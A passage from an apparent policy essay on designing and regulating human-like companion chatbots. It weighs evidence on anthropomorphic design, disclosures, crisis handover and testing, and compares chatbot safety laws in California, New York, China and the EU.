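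Protecting users from dependence can also conflict with protecting their privacy, because a provider can hardly judge whether people depend on a chatbot without analysing what they tell it. Under an early draft of China's rules on human-like AI, providers were to assess users' emotions and dependence "so long as user privacy is protected", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Adam's Law also requires operators to turn off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default for children. This is a sensible privacy measure, but there is less reason to think it will prevent attachment, because the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues found that memory mostly had no effect.

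### Competence, feelings and goodbyes

A machine should seem about as competent as it is. The best evidence is for having it express doubt in the first person, such as by saying "I'm not sure". There is less evidence about appearance. A virtual interviewer in a white coat might lead patients to mistake a screening result for a diagnosis, so the clinic should explain at the start what the program cannot do.

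As introduced in January, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) would have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I", "my" or "me" when talking to minors. The law firm Fox Rothschild does not include this ban in its list of features prohibited by the version both houses passed.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) argue in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* that human-like design can itself be a dark pattern because it exploits people's tendency to anthropomorphise. They sort systems into four levels of anthropomorphic deception.

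| Level | How the system presents itself | Possible uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | As a machine, with no human-like features | Robot vacuums, delivery robots |
| 1 | With human-like features, but openly as a machine | Information assistants |
| 2 | As having aims of its own, without correcting the impression | Exercise coaches, children's learning tools |
| 3 | As having emotions, desires or a lasting self | Talking someone out of suicide |

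Babel and colleagues want level 1 to be the standard for most uses. They would allow level 2 only for a strong reason and level 3 only in rare cases, such as when a life is at stake. Their example of level 3 is a chatbot telling a suicidal person, "I will miss you if you die".

That exception is hard to defend. A true statement, such as that a counsellor is free to talk now, might work just as well, and someone who survives partly because they believe a chatbot would miss them may later realise that it would not have. The framework is also inconsistent, because Babel and colleagues define deception as deliberate but count unintentional human-like design as deceptive. Calling such design misleading would cover careless designers without accusing them of lying.

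A chatbot can be warm without claiming to have feelings. For example, it could respond, "That sounds frightening. How long has it been going on?" A rule against claimed feelings would only exclude warm but false statements such as "I was heartbroken when you told me." The trial by Kirk and colleagues cannot show which kind of warmth increased attachment, because their warm models combined the two. The rule therefore has only indirect support, but it should have few drawbacks if designers keep the courtesy and the interest in the user.

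An AI that openly says it lacks agency or feelings may still be less helpful to users. Babel and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether a robot that denies having agency can be an effective tutor or companion. The adolescents who compared two chatbots also seem to have found the plain one less helpful. But that chatbot was both less warm and more open about having no feelings, so designers cannot tell which difference made it seem less helpful.

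The rule on goodbyes has stronger evidence, and users lose nothing by it. It needs one exception, for users whose goodbye may mean that they intend to kill themselves. The system should then ask about their safety and offer a crisis line, even if this keeps them in the conversation a little longer.

### Handover, testing and cuteness

A clinic that asks about suicide has a duty to respond to anyone who says yes. That duty does not depend on experimental evidence, but experiments can test the concern that people might confide less if they know a professional will get involved. The students in Lee's chatbot study did not confide less, but patients may react differently.

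Adam's Law requires operators to respond to only some dangers. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It may notify the parent only if doing so does not risk serious harm to the child. No similar duty applies when a child reports abuse. The law only allows the chatbot to give information about abuse, so a chatbot could comply without helping the girl who mentioned her hurt arm during her volcano homework.

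Designers' intuitions are a poor substitute for tests with the people who will use a product. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 30 American technology workers. The workers had conflicting ideas of what "humanlike" meant and relied on partial knowledge because they lacked guidance. The paper also notes that the industry has no accepted standards for developing human-like features.

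Adam's Law will require operators, by the start of 2028 and every two years after that, to run tests with children and parents to see whether they can find and use the safety features. These tests are useful, but they do not show whether a child has misunderstood the product. A toy company could also let children play with the toy and then ask them who can hear what they said, whether the toy will remember it, and whether the toy would be sad if they stopped playing.

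Testing understanding is harder with people who have dementia or intellectual disabilities, because they may forget an explanation or agree out of politeness. Testers can ask each important question in two opposite forms, such as "Does the robot keep what you say?" and "Does the robot forget what you say?" Someone who answers yes to both has probably not understood. Testers should repeat the questions on another day. A carer should also know how to turn off the recording.

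The rule on cuteness is narrow because the evidence is weak. A cute device can comfort people without recording them, as Paro does. Cute products are a concern when they collect data their users don't expect, as when a plush toy sends recordings to its maker. Even then, limiting the recordings reduces the privacy harm more directly than making the toy less cute. If a product needs a camera, the maker should put the camera where people can see it and add a light that shows when it is on.

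### A clinic with 1,000 patients

In this invented example, a clinic screens 1,000 patients for suicidal thoughts, and 100 of them have such thoughts. With a form, 50 of those 100 disclose their thoughts, and 5% of the other 900 patients also answer yes, perhaps because they misread a question. With a virtual human, 60 of the 100 disclose them, but 8% of the other 900 also answer yes because the questions are gentler. The staff can follow up 100 patients within a week.

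| Invented figures | Form | Virtual human |
|---|---|---|
| True disclosures | 50 | 60 |
| False alarms | 45 | 72 |
| Patients who need a follow-up | 95 | 132 |
| Patients followed up within a week | 95 | 100 |
| Patients with suicidal thoughts seen within a week | 50 | About 45 |

The virtual human gets ten more true disclosures, but the clinic sees fewer of the patients who need help. If the staff follow up patients in no particular order, the number they see in time is

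$$60 \times \frac{100}{132} \approx 45.$$

The clinic would need to follow up 110 patients a week to do as well as it did with the form, and 132 to see everyone. Sorting patients by urgency would help if their answers showed who was most at risk.

The assumed 20% gain is slightly high, because the gain in the second study of soldiers was about 15% and could be due to chance. Gentler questions may explain much of the larger gap in the first study, so the clinic should try rewording its form before it buys a virtual human.

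The two methods also leave different records. The form produces 1,000 sheets of ticked boxes, while the virtual human produces 1,000 recordings of faces, voices and personal stories, 900 of them from patients without suicidal thoughts. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of someone stealing the whole archive. If the clinic keeps the recordings for five years, the chance of a theft is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%,$$

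which is an average of 49 exposed recordings for ten extra true disclosures. If the clinic notes the relevant answers in the patients' files and deletes the recordings after 30 days, the average falls to less than one.

A virtual human might therefore be worth using in a clinic that has enough staff and deletes its recordings promptly. An insurer could use the same virtual human to get the same ten extra disclosures, and then use them to refuse claims. The people interviewed would then bear the risk of a leak and might get no help in return.

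### Reminders that the system is not human

Lawmakers often require companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human. This notice is useful when users would otherwise think they were talking to a person, for example on the telephone or when the chatbot has a human name and photograph. But many users of companion chatbots already know they are talking to a machine.

Knowing this did not stop people in the ten-country research from rating a chatbot as humanlike, nor did it protect people from flattery in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Freire and colleagues call seeing a mind in fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", similar to seeing a face in a cloud. They suggest that knowing the truth may not be enough to prevent it.

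Reminders might still have some effect, since an AI label made people feel less close to a chatbot and the video about AI as a machine made them slightly more careful. But those experiments didn't test the notices the laws require, which reappear during a long conversation.

These notices can also come too late for most users to see them. California's first companion chatbot law requires one every three hours of continuing use for users the operator knows to be minors. The average Character.AI user, at two hours a day, would never see one, and participants in the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, whose daily conversations lasted only minutes, wouldn't either.

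Reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person may also hurt those with nobody else to talk to. A widower who talks to a chatbot at night probably already knows that it isn't a person, and a reminder during a painful conversation could make him feel more alone. It could also prompt him to call a friend or relative. Which is more likely may depend on whether he has anyone to call, so a trial that reported only the average effect could miss harm to the most isolated users.

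Reminding users that they are not talking to a human could increase disclosure for some of them, because they may take it to mean that nobody will read the conversation. Participants in the SimSensei experiment got much the same impression when they were told that a computer controlled the interviewer. A better notice would also tell users that people may read what they write: "This is a computer program. The company keeps this conversation, and its staff may read it."

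To test this, researchers could randomly assign regular users of a companion chatbot to receive no reminder, a reminder that the chatbot is not human, or one that also explains who can read the conversation. They should measure distress, disclosure and contact with other people over several months, and analyse isolated users separately. Because reminders might harm isolated users, a clinician should be able to stop the reminders for anyone who gets worse.

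### What the law requires

Most laws that deal directly with companion chatbots are less than two years old. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that 12 American states had passed some form of chatbot safety law as of July 2026. The table compares six laws relevant to these design rules.

| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Notice that the system is AI | Rules on attachment or leaving |
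|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled; also for known minors, with reminders every three hours | Break reminders for known minors |
| California, Adam's Law | Signed; most duties start on 1 July 2027 | Repeated in long conversations with children | No claims of emotion to children; no discouraging breaks |
| New York, 2025 law | In force | Every three hours | None specific |
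| New York, 2026 law | Signed; starts on 1 January 2027 | No suggestion to minors that the AI is human | No simulated companionship with minors |
| China, interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | For all users | No inducing dependence; no obstructing exit |
| EU AI Act | Bans since February 2025; chatbot notices since August 2026 | At the first interaction, unless obvious | A general ban on harmful exploitation of vulnerability |

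California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), also requires operators to maintain a protocol for suicidal users. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The bill originally required reminders every three hours for adults too. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments removed that requirement and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support as a result.

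Adam's Law goes much further for children. Operators must take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from claiming emotions, expressing romantic interest, using excessive flattery or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child can use an operator's chatbots for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Operators also cannot sell personal information they gather from children through the chatbot. A chatbot must not try to diagnose or treat a child unless it was designed for that purpose and US medical-device and health-privacy rules apply to it. This should rule out many amateur "therapist" characters.

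Adam's Law deletes the first law's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminders. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new obligations start on 1 July, as Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law*. The text does not delay the deletion, so California may have neither the old reminders nor the new ones for six months. The general duties to prevent deception and respond to suicidal users would remain.

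New York has a similar combination of laws. Its 2025 law requires companion chatbot companies to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, as WSHU (2025) reports. A newer law, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on 28 October, bans a dozen companion chatbot features for users under 18. Under this law, the chatbot cannot suggest that it has emotions or an actual relationship with the child, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

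China's measures protect adults as well as children. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must not induce emotional dependence or damage users' relationships with other people. They must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and let users copy and delete their conversations. They need separate consent to train models on sensitive information from those conversations, unless another law allows it. For users who show signs of excessive dependence, the firm lists duties that include pop-up reminders and notices after every two hours of continuous use. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and they must give older users safety warnings and guidance on healthy use.

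The penalties differ greatly. Under the Chinese measures, the highest fine is about $30,000, which a large company might treat as a business expense, but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service. Under Adam's Law, a negligent violation that affected 1,000 children could cost up to $5 million, and an intentional one up to $15 million. New York's new law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

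The EU AI Act has the broadest scope of these laws but is less specific about companions. It bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities caused by age, disability, or social or economic situation, if it seriously distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A toy that manipulates young children could fall under this ban. It is less clear whether loneliness or recent grief counts as a social situation, and a regulator would still have to show actual or likely significant harm, not just attachment.

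The EU's duty to tell people that they are talking to AI has applied since 2 August 2026. Mondaq (2026) reports that breaches of the transparency rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's guidelines on these rules are not binding. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines* reports that a draft of the guidelines treated robotic companion pets as needing an explicit notice. Notifying a buyer would be simple, but a resident with dementia might forget the notice within minutes, and repeating it could upset her.

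Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the transparency rules also require organisations to tell people when they use AI to recognise their emotions. An organisation that screened patients with a virtual interviewer that inferred sadness from their faces would therefore have to tell them about the emotion recognition, as well as that the interviewer was artificial.

Laws on companion chatbots mostly don't cover AI interviews by officials and insurers. California's definition excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's operations, and China's measures exclude services without continuing emotional interaction. Both exclusions would probably cover an insurer's friendly claims interviewer. In Europe, stricter rules for high-risk systems can apply to AI that helps decide asylum claims, public benefits or health insurance, but a 2026 agreement postponed the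 deadline for these rules to December 2027.

The laws therefore match the evidence only partly. China's ban on obstructing users who try to leave matches one of the best-supported rules and applies to adults. Almost every law requires some notice that the system is artificial, although the evidence for repeated notices is weak. None of the provisions described here requires a character, when asked, to say who can read the conversation. European data protection law requires companies to tell people who receives their data, but companies usually do this in a privacy notice that a distressed user may never open.

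### Uniform limits, adult choice and the cost of coldness

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found differences between Brazil and Japan that favour adapting limits to each country. But those exploratory results concerned human-like design and a sociable manner, not false promises. A company could use formal language in one country and jokes in another while following the same rules on privacy and goodbyes in both.

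Researchers also disagree about whom the law should treat as vulnerable. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese journal article, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise China's measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups and propose adding mental state. This would cover a depressed adult whom an age limit misses, but it would also give companies a reason to assess every user's mental health, and those assessments would create another sensitive record. Rules that protect everyone, such as requiring an easy exit, avoid this problem.

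*AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report based on a Stanford workshop that Anthropic helped to organise, describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". If that is right, rules that cover only products sold as companions will miss people who confide in a general assistant. California's definition partly addresses this by covering chatbots capable of meeting social needs, whatever their makers call them. Workshop participants broadly agreed that companions should help people practise human relationships rather than replace them, but disagreed about how much intimacy a companion should allow and when protecting adults becomes paternalistic.

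Unlike truthful answers and easy exits, time limits and bans on romantic characters are open to the objection that they restrict adults' choices. Many adults enjoy such characters without apparent harm, and the state does not usually limit how long people may spend on a hobby. But someone in a crisis may make choices they would reject a week later. One compromise is to let adults set their own limits in advance, such as no conversations after midnight, and make those limits slow to remove. This respects the judgment of adults at a calmer time, but does little for someone who never sets a limit.

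Companies also object to the cost. An analysis by the California Assembly records complaints that Adam's Law was too prescriptive and would burden start-ups. The final law exempts operators with annual revenue under $500 million from independent audits until 2032. This exemption helps new companies, but it probably also covers many makers of talking toys, whose failures helped show why children's products need testing.

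The disagreement matters most for the rules on warmth, because a strict ban could prevent disclosures that help people. New York's list of prohibited features includes asking unprompted questions about emotions and using health information from an earlier session. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says the wording doesn't make clear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

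Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to check on 15-year-olds between appointments. The chatbot would need to ask unprompted how they feel, and to remember that one of them had suicidal thoughts last week. If the law covers such a chatbot, its most useful questions could be illegal. An exemption for tools that clinicians supervise would allow these questions. The ban would still apply to companion chatbots that use them to keep a child talking.
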